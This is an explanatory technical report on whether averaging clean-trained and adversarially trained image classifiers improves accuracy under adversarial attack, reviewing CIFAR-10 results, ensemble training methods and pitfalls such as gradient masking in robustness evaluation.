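# Averaging clean-trained and adversarially trained models: what it does to accuracy under attack

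## What is being averaged, and what counts as an attack?

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers and returns a class, such as "cat" or "lorry". Small changes to those numbers, often too slight for a person to notice, can make an otherwise accurate classifier return the wrong class. Researchers call a picture altered in this way an adversarial example. An ensemble combines the outputs of several classifiers into a single answer, and is an old way of getting more accuracy out of imperfect models. This report covers ensembles in which some classifiers were trained only on ordinary pictures and others on pictures with small adversarial changes. The ensemble is then tested against an attack that makes larger changes than any used in training.

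Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, so a classifier's input is 3,072 numbers.

### Perturbations and their budget

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual definition of an adversarial example. For a picture x that the classifier labels correctly, a picture z is an adversarial example if the classifier gives z a different label, every value in z lies in the permitted range (0 to 1), and the distance between x and z is at most ε. ε is called the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how distance is measured.

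The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single value. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a common budget, ε = 8/255 (about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale), lets the attacker move every value up or down by up to eight levels. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and the attacker chooses separately for all 3,072 values. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change one value by half the full range, or all 3,072 by a little over two levels each. Budgets in different norms therefore can't be compared directly, and "robust at 0.5" in one paper may be a much weaker or stronger claim than "robust at 8/255" in another.

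Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a change of eight levels out of 255 matters because small changes add up across many inputs. Suppose a model multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results. An attacker who shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by ε times the number of inputs times the average size of a weight. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, the increase is about 96 times the average size of a weight, although no single pixel has changed visibly. Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

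### Scores, probabilities and margin

A classifier with K classes first computes K unbounded scores, z_1 to z_K, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The class with the largest logit also has the largest probability, so a single model's decision is the same whichever one uses. The choice matters a good deal when several models are combined. Multiplying all of a model's logits by ten changes none of its decisions, but it pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1 and gives the model ten times the weight in any average of logits.

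The margin m is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class. It runs from −1 (certain and wrong) to +1 (certain and right), and the model is correct when m is above zero.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a named attack has altered them within a stated budget. Robust accuracy is always an upper estimate, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist.

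### How an attack searches

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss, which is how the loss changes with each pixel value. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, usually cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability). The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

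Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. In its ℓ∞ form one step is

x_next = Π( x_now + s · sign(gradient of the loss at x_now) )

where s is the step size and Π, the projection, pulls any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the edge of the allowed range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against seven steps of two levels each, with a budget of eight levels. Seven such steps could carry a value fourteen levels away, so the projection does real work.

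Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the model with altered pictures. A test picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest attack possible.

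Measured robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack. Mądry and colleagues' network, tested at ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. A weak attack can make almost any defence look good, so a robust accuracy figure is almost impossible to interpret unless the attack is reported with it.

### Training against attack, and what it costs

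Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε_train of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, L the loss, y the correct label, δ the perturbation and ε_train the budget used in training. The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and PGD approximates it. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed pictures. In practice, the trainer perturbs each picture in a batch against the current model, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed batch, and repeats. The perturbations have to be recomputed for each batch because every adjustment changes the model.

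Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary pictures. The architecture that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training at 8/255.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a toy problem in which such a loss is unavoidable. There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The first input feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and otherwise equals −y. Each of the other d features is a random number with variance 1 and an average of ηy, where η is tiny. Any one of these weak features is almost useless for predicting the class, but with η = 3/√d, a classifier that uses the mean of all d is right more than 99% of the time. If an attacker shifts every feature by 2η against the true class, each weak feature's average becomes −ηy, and the same classifier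 is right less than 1% of the time. With d = 10,000 the required shift is only 0.06, far too small to change the sign of the first feature. A classifier that uses only the sign of that feature is therefore right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

Their theorem covers every classifier on this problem. If a classifier's clean error rate is at most δ, its robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η or more is at most δ · p/(1 − p). For p = 0.95 the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can't have more than 19% robust accuracy.

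Real photographs seem to contain something like these weak features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) built a training set in which only the features an attacker can overturn helped predict the label. Models trained on it still did well on the ordinary test set. These "non-robust" features carry real information about the class, and adversarial training teaches a model not to rely on them.

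It is less clear how far the toy problem carries over. Tsipras and colleagues built the conflict into their data by assuming that no classifier for it is both very accurate and robust. In their experiments, adversarial training raised clean accuracy when training data was scarce, most visibly on MNIST's handwritten digits, and the loss of clean accuracy appeared as the amount of data grew. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) cites work arguing that a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust on the standard benchmarks. Still, the models people actually train generally show the trade-off.

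Adversarial training also varies in strength. In *Revisiting Ensembles in an Adversarial Context*, Saligrama and Leclerc (2020) trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 at three ℓ2 budgets. They trained with PGD and do not name a separate attack for testing.

| Training budget (ℓ2) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.22 | Robust accuracy at 0.35 | Robust accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean data only) | 94.64% | 13.5% | 2.57% | 0.44% |
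| 0.22 | 92.86% | 81.24% | 71.71% | 59.47% |
| 0.5 | 88.30% | 81.31% | 78.11% | 68.73% |

Training at 0.22 lowered clean accuracy by less than two points and provided most of the protection. Increasing this to 0.5 lowered clean accuracy by another four and a half points. It raised robust accuracy by about nine more points against the largest attack and by almost nothing against the smallest.

ε_test is the budget of the attack at test time. A model is clean-trained if its training data contained no perturbed pictures, and robust if it contained any, whatever their budget. A robust model is weakly adapted when its ε_train is smaller than ε_test, as the model in the middle row is against an attack of 0.5. A perturbation is strong when its budget exceeds the one used to train the ensemble's members.

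### Three ways to combine the members

Let an ensemble have N members with non-negative weights λ_1 to λ_N that sum to 1. Member n gives class i the logit z_i(n) and the probability p_i(n). Each of the three basic rules computes a total for every class and picks the class with the largest:

- Probability averaging, or soft voting: P_i = λ_1 p_i(1) + … + λ_N p_i(N)
- Logit averaging: Z_i = λ_1 z_i(1) + … + λ_N z_i(N)
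- Majority vote, or hard voting: V_i = the number of members whose top class is i

An invented example shows how voting, probability averaging and logit averaging can give different answers. Three equally weighted members classify an input as "cat", which is correct, or "dog". Two robust members each give cat a logit of 2 and dog a logit of 0, which makes cat 88% likely. The third member is clean-trained, and an attack has made it give cat 0 and dog 10, so its probability for cat is almost zero. The vote returns cat, two to one, and so does probability averaging, with about 59%. Logit averaging returns dog, because the average logit is 3.3 for dog and 1.3 for cat. One member can shift the averaged logits by any amount, whereas its weight limits how far it can shift the averaged probabilities. Probability averaging can still fail. If the attack also lowers the two robust members' logit for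 cat from 2 to 1, the averaged probability of cat drops to about 49%, while the vote still returns cat. The example shows how the averaging rules can fail, but not which rule does best on real models under a real attack.

For mixtures of the two kinds of model, the clean share c is the fraction of the total weight that clean-trained members hold, and w = 1 − c is the fraction that robust members hold. With one model of each kind, probability averaging becomes

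P_i = c · p_i(clean) + w · p_i(robust)

The margin of this average is at least c · m(clean) + w · m(robust), with equality when there are only two classes. A fooled member therefore reduces the average's margin in proportion to its weight and its confidence, and the other members' margins must be large enough to offset the reduction.

The letter α needs watching in the original papers. Bai and colleagues use it for the weight on the robust model, which is w. Saligrama and Leclerc use it for the budget on which the members trained, which is ε_train. "α = 0.5" thus means an even mixture in the first paper and fairly heavy adversarial training in the second. (Mądry and colleagues also have an α, the step size of PGD.)

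### What the attacker knows

A white-box attack on the ensemble uses full knowledge of every member and of the combining rule. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) treated the ensemble as a single differentiable model and ran PGD on the loss of the averaged output. Each step then moves in the direction that most increases that loss, even if some members would be easier to fool in another direction. Attack software generally expects logits, so giving it averaged probabilities in effect adds a second softmax, which can hide the gradient and make the ensemble look more robust than it is. Bai and colleagues therefore take the logarithm of the averaged probabilities before attacking, which leaves the predicted class unchanged.

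In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and applies it to another model or to an ensemble. This is often much weaker than computing the perturbation on the target itself. Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust network with seven steps of PGD at 8/255. Its accuracy was 50.0% when they computed the attack on the network itself, 64.2% when they computed it on an independently trained robust copy, and 86.0% when they computed it on a clean-trained copy, compared with 87.3% under no attack. An ensemble's accuracy under perturbations computed on only one of its members may therefore be weak evidence of robustness.

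Attacks still transfer well enough to be a concern, particularly between clean-trained models. This may be because, as in Tsipras and colleagues' toy problem, classifiers trained separately on the same kind of data rely on the same weak features, so a perturbation that overturns those features for one classifier overturns them for the rest. Adding more clean-trained models to an ensemble may therefore add fewer independent predictions than their number suggests.

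In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) trained a single model on perturbations taken from several other models. Despite the title, the result isn't an ensemble in the sense used here, because only one model makes predictions at test time.

### The question

Of Saligrama and Leclerc's three models, the clean-trained one classifies 94.64% of clean pictures correctly but almost none under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5. The model adversarially trained at 0.22 has slightly lower clean accuracy and gets 59.47% right under that attack. The model trained at the full 0.5 gets 68.73% right under attack but only 88.30% on clean pictures. Can an ensemble of the first two come close to the clean accuracy of the first model and the robust accuracy of the third, when ε_test is larger than every ε_train in the ensemble and the attacker can see the whole ensemble?

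## Does averaging by itself make models more robust?

To fool an ensemble, an attacker needs a single perturbation that fools enough of its members at once. If the members classify pictures in different ways, there may be no such perturbation within the attacker's budget, so the ensemble should be harder to fool than any of its members.

Something like this does happen on small problems. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Rashomon sets, collections of models that reach almost the same accuracy on the same data by different means. They picked up to ten dissimilar decision trees from such a set and searched exhaustively for perturbations that fooled all of them at once. The more trees the attack had to fool, the more accuracy the trees kept, probably because fewer perturbations worked on all of them. But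 an attacker doesn't have to fool every member of an ensemble. A vote fails once more than half the members agree on the same wrong class, and an average can fail with fewer wrong members if they are confident enough.

### What independent failures would buy

Hsu and colleagues also prove a bound for majority votes. Take an odd number k of models and some rule that perturbs each input. Suppose that each model is wrong on a perturbed input with probability at most p, that p is below one half, and that the models fail independently of one another. Then the probability that at least half of them are wrong is at most

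exp(−k · D(½‖p)) = (2√(p(1 − p)))^k

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a coin with probability p is from a fair one. The quantity in the outer brackets is below 1 whenever p is below one half, so the bound shrinks exponentially as the ensemble grows.

For a worked case, let an attack fool each of five independent members on 30% of pictures, and count the vote as lost when three, four or five members are wrong:

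10 · 0.3³ · 0.7² + 5 · 0.3⁴ · 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.1323 + 0.0284 + 0.0024 ≈ 0.163

If five members fail independently and each has 70% robust accuracy, their majority vote has about 84%. With eleven members it would have 92%. The theorem's bound is much looser, a 65% failure rate for five members. Voting lowers robust accuracy when p, each member's failure rate, is above one half. If each of the five members fails on 70% of pictures, the vote fails on 84%. Clean-trained models under a white-box attack usually fail on more than half of pictures, so a vote among them wouldn't be more robust even if their failures were perfectly independent.

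Independence is also a strong assumption. Some pictures are hard for every model, and models trained on the same data tend to share weak features. An attacker who can see the whole ensemble will look for perturbations that make its members fail together, so independence depends on the attack as well as the models.

A second theorem by Hsu and colleagues lets the failures of any two members have a correlation of up to ρ. As the ensemble grows, the bound then no longer falls to zero. It approaches

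ρp(1 − p) / ( ρp(1 − p) + (½ − p)² )

With p = 0.3, a correlation of only 0.08 brings this limit to about 30%, the failure rate of a single member. A real ensemble may fail less often than this bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement over a single member once failures are even mildly correlated.

Hsu and colleagues took ten image classifiers with 97% clean accuracy on a benchmark of animal photographs and attacked each with ten steps of PGD at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. On average, accuracy fell to 44% for the attacked model and 62% for the other nine. Hsu and colleagues see the 18-point difference as good news because they propose switching to another model after an attack is detected. The result is less encouraging for an ensemble, because the attack lowered the other models' accuracy by two thirds as much as the target's. However, the ten classifiers shared one frozen feature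 extractor, so separately trained networks may share fewer weaknesses.

Partial differences between members can still help, even against an attacker with full access to the models. The simplest case is a linear model, the weighted sum in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument. Hsu and colleagues show how much an ℓ2 attack of size ε computed on one linear model lowers a second model's score for the correct class. The drop is ε times the length of the second model's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between the two models' weight vectors, so it is largest when the vectors point the same way and zero when they are at right angles. If two models have weight vectors of length 1 at right angles, their average has a weight vector of length 0.71, and the best possible attack on it lowers its score by 0.71ε. If the two members started with equal scores, the average withstands a perturbation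 about 1.4 times as large as either member could, whereas averaging two models with identical weights gives no gain.

### Two networks averaged

Grefenstette and colleagues tested how much of this holds in deep networks. They trained Wide ResNets, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 and averaged their output probabilities. The members differed only in their random starting weights. Using a further network to decide how much each member counted for each picture worked about as well as a plain average. The attacks on the ensemble were white-box, at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, and used a version of PGD that chooses its steps with the Adam optimiser. Adversarial training used seven steps of a similar attack and gave equal weight to clean and perturbed pictures.

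| Model | Clean accuracy | After 20 PGD steps | After 500 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clean-trained network | 95% | 9% | 4% |
| Two clean-trained networks, averaged | 95% | 38% | 2% |
| One adversarially trained network | 84% | 45% | 44% |
| One wider adversarially trained network | 85% | 47% | 47% |
| Two networks adversarially trained separately, then averaged | – | – | 47% |
| Two networks adversarially trained jointly | 87% | 52% | 52% |

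The figures come from the point in training when each model did best against a weak attack. For the separately trained pair, Grefenstette and colleagues tabulated only the results after 500 steps.

Averaging two clean-trained networks makes an attack take more steps, but the attack still succeeds on almost every input. After 20 attack steps, the pair has 38% robust accuracy, compared with 9% for one network (30% and 1% at the end of training). After 500 steps, the pair does slightly worse than the single network. The attack may take longer because of gradient masking, in which a model gives an attack little gradient to follow even though adversarial examples exist.

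Averaging two clean-trained networks gave no advantage against a transfer attack. Grefenstette and colleagues computed perturbations on two other clean-trained networks, a Wide ResNet and one of a different design, and applied them to every model in the study. The single clean-trained network kept 26% accuracy, the averaged pair 22% and an average of four 24%. The adversarially trained models kept between 81% and 86%. Any differences in what the clean-trained networks had learned were not enough to protect their average from perturbations computed on other networks.

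Averaging two adversarially trained networks helped a little. The separately trained pair kept 47% accuracy after 500 steps, compared with 44% for the single network. But the pair had twice as many parameters, and one wider network of about the same total size also kept 47%. This suggests that averaging helps about as much as using the same computation for a larger model. Grefenstette and colleagues didn't publish how much results varied between training runs, so a three-point difference is hard to interpret. The jointly trained pair had a larger lead, scoring eight points above the single network and five above both the separately trained pair and the wider network.

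### What joint training changes

In separate training, each member n has its own loss:

L(y, p(n)(x)) + L(y, p(n)(x̃_n))

Here x̃_n is a picture perturbed to fool member n alone. In joint training there is one loss for the whole ensemble, computed on the averaged probabilities P:

L(y, P(x)) + L(y, P(x̃))

and x̃ is a picture perturbed to fool the average. Joint training therefore changes two things. The members practise against the attack that the ensemble will face, and the loss measures the ensemble's mistakes instead of each member's.

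The second change strongly affects what each member learns. Suppose one member gives the correct class of a perturbed picture a probability of 0.1 and the other gives it 0.9. If the weak member trains alone, raising its 0.1 to 0.11 lowers its cross-entropy loss by about 0.095. Under the joint loss, the same improvement lowers the loss by about 0.01, because the averaged probability is already 0.5. Joint training therefore pushes the weak member much less to improve on pictures its partner already handles, so the members can specialise.

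Grefenstette and colleagues found ensemble members that look specialised in this way. They trained four networks jointly, then used PGD to attack each network alone and the ensemble as a whole, doubling the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling. The budget was again 8/255.

| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 63.8% | 34.4% |
| Member 2 | 79.1% | 43.9% |
| Member 3 | 69.1% | 38.7% |
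| Member 4 | 49.0% | 23.7% |
| Ensemble | 87.6% | 49.7% |

The fourth member gets fewer than half of clean pictures right, yet the ensemble beats its best member by more than eight points on clean pictures and by almost six under attack. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest that the members are more confident on the pictures they classify robustly, so their correct answers count for more in the average than their wrong ones. They didn't test this explanation, and they couldn't rule out that a stronger attack would lower the ensemble's accuracy.

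Averaging helps this ensemble, since no member does as well alone, but its members were trained from the start to be averaged. Averaging two finished models is closer to the case of the separately trained pair, which gained about three points. Going from two jointly trained members to four did not improve accuracy under 20 steps of PGD (both kept 52%), far from the exponential improvement that independence would give. These networks were also trained at the budget used in the test, so the results don't show how an average of networks trained at smaller budgets would do.

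### Training members to differ

If shared failures are the obstacle, one remedy is to train the members to fail differently. Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) adds a term to the loss that rewards members for spreading their probability over different wrong classes. They should still agree on the correct class, or clean accuracy would suffer. This could help if, for example, an attack leaves each of three members with a probability of 0.4 for "cat", which is correct, and 0.6 for one wrong class. If all three favour "dog", it averages 0.6 and the ensemble is wrong. If they favour "dog", "frog" and "horse" respectively, each wrong class averages 0.2 and the ensemble correctly predicts "cat", which averages 0.4. However, a white-box attacker can search for a perturbation that pushes all three towards "dog".

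DVERGE instead works on the inputs, isolating the non-robust features that each member relies on and training the other members to withstand perturbations that exploit them. A third method, TRS, pushes the members' loss gradients towards right angles, much as in the linear example, and smooths the members so that their outputs change less abruptly.

Two later papers tested all three methods on CIFAR-10, averaging the outputs of ResNet-20 members, with an ℓ∞ attack budget of about 8/255. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (Deng and Mu, 2023) used eight members, and *Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used three.

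| Method | Eight members, 20-step PGD | Eight members, AutoAttack | Three members, 20-step PGD | Three members, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 39.63% | 35.53% | 45.98% | 36.05% |
| DVERGE | 41.39% | 39.20% | 48.72% | 44.27% |
| TRS | 12.32% | 9.10% | 45.74% | 39.06% |

TRS has 9% accuracy under AutoAttack in one study and 39% in the other. Having more members can't easily explain a drop of that size, so the two groups probably trained the method differently, and rankings of these methods call for some caution. Neither comparison includes a single adversarially trained ResNet-20, so neither shows how much any ensemble gains over one of its members.

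Deng and Mu also tried to explain in theory why an ensemble of adversarially trained networks should beat a single one. They consider "ambiguous pairs", two very similar pictures that belong to different classes. Adversarial training makes such pairs harder to classify, because it teaches a network to change its output slowly as the input changes. Say picture A shows a cat and picture B shows a dog. One network gives A a probability of 0.8 for cat, but also gives B 0.55 for cat. A second network gives B 0.8 for dog, but also gives A 0.55 for dog. Each network gets one picture right. Their average gives the correct class about 0.63 on both pictures, because the correct prediction is more confident than the wrong one.

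Deng and Mu prove that, on such pairs, averaging two networks gives a lower expected error than using one. The proof requires each network to show this pattern of a confident success and a milder failure with a probability of at least 42.5%, and it covers only two simple fully connected networks. More importantly for robustness, the theorem concerns errors on a fixed set of pictures, not on perturbations that an attacker chooses after seeing the average. It supports the idea that averaging can repair some of the damage that adversarial training does to fine distinctions, but it provides little evidence about worst-case attacks.

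Their training method, interactive global adversarial training (iGAT), is designed to strengthen the pattern that the theorem relies on. It starts from an existing ensemble and computes perturbations against the ensemble as a whole. Each perturbed picture then goes to one member for further training, usually one that already gives the correct class a high probability. With eight members, the one with the highest probability gets the picture about half the time, the next a quarter of the time, and so on. When the ensemble is wrong, an extra penalty applies to the most confident prediction of any member.

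Adding iGAT to ADP raised accuracy from 39.63% to 46.27% under 20-step PGD, from 35.53% to 40.36% under AutoAttack, and from 82.14% to 84.96% on clean images. Deng and Mu report improvements of "up to 17%", which is the 6.6-point PGD gain in relative terms. Of the ensembles tested on CIFAR-10, ADP benefited most. Adding iGAT to DVERGE raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.3 points. On CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes, iGAT lowered the AutoAttack accuracy of one of the four ensembles by about a point.

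The assignment rule seems to matter. In a separate test on ADP, Deng and Mu assigned each perturbed picture to a random member and got 42.60% accuracy under PGD, compared with 46.25% for the full method. Favouring the members that did worst on the picture gave 41.31%.

Li and colleagues proposed collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT), which gives more weight to pictures on which the ensemble is divided. With three members a, b and c, the training of member a looks at the probabilities that b and c give to the correct class of a perturbed picture. If b and c agree, a can rarely change the result. If they disagree, a has the deciding say. CEAT therefore multiplies one term of a's loss, which penalises differences between its outputs on the clean and the perturbed picture, by

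exp( μ · |h_b − h_c| )

where h_b and h_c are the two probabilities and μ is a constant. With μ = 5, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a weight of about 55, and equal probabilities give a weight of 1. A similar term covers clean pictures.

CEAT's accuracy was 85.74% on clean images, 59.25% under 20-step PGD and 51.75% under AutoAttack. Both robust accuracies are well above the others in the comparison, but most of that lead doesn't come from CEAT's new terms. Li and colleagues also report a baseline without those terms, in which images are perturbed to fool the averaged ensemble and each member trains on them with its own ordinary loss. This baseline reaches 56.36% under PGD, nearly eight points more than DVERGE. The new terms add 2.9 points, of which the weighting by disagreement accounts for only about 0.8.

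This agrees with what Grefenstette and colleagues found, and suggests that much of the benefit of joint training comes from attacking the whole ensemble during training, even when each member keeps its own loss. However, the rival methods also differ from the baseline in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate this effect.

Li and colleagues didn't report AutoAttack results for the baseline, so it isn't certain that the last 2.9 points would hold under a stronger attack. They found that raising μ increased accuracy under PGD but slightly lowered it under AutoAttack. However, adding the new terms to other methods also improved accuracy under AutoAttack, from 36.05% to 42.97% for ADP and from 44.27% to 47.26% for DVERGE. Using networks of three different depths, or adding a fourth identical member, raised CEAT's accuracy under AutoAttack by about one point, to about 53%.

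### Ordinary ensembles in recent tests

Recent tests of ensembles without these training methods give mixed results. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) compares a single network with a model labelled as an ensemble under the one-step FGSM attack. At ε = 0.03 on CIFAR-10, the ensemble kept 16.4% accuracy and the single network 5.8%. On MNIST, the ensemble kept 35.0% and the single network 49.8%, and the single network was ahead at every budget from 0.01 to 0.05. FGSM is a weak attack, so the ensemble's advantage on CIFAR-10 may disappear under a stronger one, as the advantage Grefenstette and colleagues observed did between 20 and 500 steps.

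Findings also conflict in network intrusion detection, where a classifier sorts records of network traffic into normal and malicious. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) reviews two earlier studies. Rigaki and Garcia tested voting ensembles against FGSM and an attack that alters only a few selected features, and found that the ensembles didn't necessarily do better than single models. Debicha and colleagues tested ensembles against FGSM and PGD, and found that the ensembles did do better. The studies used different mixes of models and different attacks, so it's hard to say which difference was responsible.

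Alatawi's own ensemble included adversarial training, and its members learned to recognise perturbed records as a separate class. The average share of perturbed malicious records that passed as normal fell from 41% to 3% across eight attacks. All eight were transfer attacks computed on a single, different neural network, and an attacker who could compute perturbations against the ensemble itself might evade detection much more often.

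## How can a real gain be told from a weak attack?

Robust accuracy counts the inputs a model still classifies correctly under attack, whether because no adversarial example exists within the budget or because the attack missed one. If the attack searches less well on an ensemble than on its individual members, the ensemble will look more robust than they are, whether or not it is. Ensembles have more parts that can interfere with the search, so this error tends to overstate their robustness.

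### The gap between measured and true robustness

For each picture that a classifier gets right, there is some smallest perturbation δ* that makes it answer wrongly. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define the true robust accuracy at a budget ε as

ρ*(ε) = the share of pictures for which ‖δ*‖ > ε

For a large network, nobody can compute exactly δ*, the smallest perturbation that fools the model. An attack finds a perturbation that works, but its size d is never smaller than ‖δ*‖. Suppose a change of five levels out of 255 would fool the model on a certain picture, but the smallest change the attack finds is nine levels. At ε = 8/255 the picture counts as robust, although it isn't. More computation can bring the measured robust accuracy down towards the true value but never below it, as long as the attack stays within its budget ε.

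Stronger attacks seem to lower the measured accuracy of ordinary adversarially trained networks only slightly. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024), running 17 attacks in sequence on top-ranked CIFAR-10 models lowered accuracy by at most 0.99 points compared with AutoAttack. All 17 could be missing the same adversarial examples, so true accuracy under attack could still be lower, but years of new attacks have changed these numbers very little. For some ensembles, however, stronger attacks have lowered accuracy by about 50 points.

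### How an ensemble can mislead an attack

The usual cause of a large gap is gradient masking. According to *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), real robustness moves the boundary at which the model's answer changes further from the picture, whereas masking leaves the boundary as close as before but the gradient no longer points towards it. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists three ways a gradient can become useless: the model contains operations without a proper derivative, it behaves randomly at test time, or its gradients are too small or too large to compute with. An ensemble can have all three problems.

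A saturated softmax produces very small gradients. With two classes and a gap of g between their logits, the probability of the correct class is p = 1/(1 + exp(−g)), which changes with g at the rate p(1 − p). For a robust member with a gap of 2, p is 0.88 and the rate is about 0.1. A very confident clean-trained member might have a gap of 20, which gives a rate of about 0.000000002. If the ensemble averages their probabilities with equal weight, a change in the robust member's gap counts about fifty million times as much in the gradient as an equal change in the clean-trained member's. The attack then uses its whole perturbation budget on the robust member, although the clean-trained one would have been much easier to fool. Taking the logarithm of the averaged probabilities, as Bai and colleagues do, doesn't restore the lost gradient. An evaluation of a mixed ensemble has to rule out this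 problem, for example by also using a loss that works on the members' logits.

Majority voting gives no gradient because the number of members that predict a class is a whole number, and a tiny change to a pixel almost never alters it. An attack on a vote therefore needs a smooth substitute, such as the averaged probabilities. The evaluator then tests the resulting perturbations on the vote, but this may miss perturbations that would fool the vote and not the substitute.

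Testing an ensemble with perturbations computed on only one member can also overstate its robustness. In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020) studied ensembles in which each member learned from images transformed in its own way, such as by shifting, flipping or rotating them. DeepFool, an attack that treats the network as roughly linear to find a nearby boundary, reduced the ensemble's accuracy only slightly when they computed it on a single member. When they combined the perturbations from all members, the same attack cut accuracy to around 20%. PGD cut accuracy to 33% on average even with perturbations from one member.

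Ensembles built on transformations that discard information, such as compression or filtering, did better, with about 50% accuracy under PGD. Liao and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from these transformations rather than the number of members. But because it is hard to map a perturbation back through such a transformation to the original image, they could test these ensembles only with transfer attacks, and some of the advantage may be masking.

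Randomness can also hide adversarial examples. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) shows images on which a standard attack fooled neither member of a randomised ensemble, but an adapted attack fooled both. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong gradient masking in fully differentiable networks, so a model can mask its gradients without voting or other non-differentiable steps.

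### Three combined defences that failed

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. They distinguish a static attacker, who attacks the classifier as if it had no defence, from an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. The inventors of the defences had reported good results against static attackers. He, Wei and colleagues attacked adaptively, using an optimiser that looks for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that fools the whole system. They drew 100 test pictures from each benchmark and kept those the models classified correctly.

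Feature squeezing runs a classifier on a picture, on a copy with fewer colours and on a smoothed copy, and rejects the picture if its outputs differ too much. Reducing colours should remove small changes to many pixels, and smoothing should remove large changes to a few.

The "specialists+1" ensemble has one generalist classifier for all classes and two specialists for each class, which makes 21 classifiers for ten classes. One specialist covers the classes that attacks most often confuse with that class, and the other covers the rest. If the generalist and every relevant specialist agree, the system accepts their answer. Otherwise it takes a majority vote, and low agreement is a sign of an attack.

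He and colleagues built the remaining defence themselves from three independently published detectors, and rejected a picture if any detector flagged it. They then measured the average size of the perturbation needed to fool each combination.

| Defence | Benchmark | ℓ2 size without defence | ℓ2 size against the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
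| Specialists+1 | MNIST | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The attacks on feature squeezing and on the specialists succeeded for every picture. The attacks on the specialists made the generalist and all relevant specialists agree on a wrong class that He and colleagues had picked at random, so the system's confidence was as high as it could be. Against the three detectors, the necessary perturbation grew by about 60%, to an ℓ2 size of 0.18, but spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, that is less than one level out of 255 per value.

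Combining defences added some robustness in most cases. On MNIST, fooling feature squeezing took a perturbation 23% larger than fooling colour reduction alone. He et al. describe these perturbations as still very small, but that understates their size on MNIST, where 4.76 amounts to about 43 levels per pixel. Their conclusion holds better for CIFAR-10.

One of their results also shows how an attack can overestimate robustness. On CIFAR-10, colour reduction alone required an average perturbation of 0.95, compared with 0.60 for the full combination. Since a picture that gets past the combination will nearly always fool the classifier after colour reduction too, the attack on colour reduction alone had probably missed smaller perturbations that would have worked.

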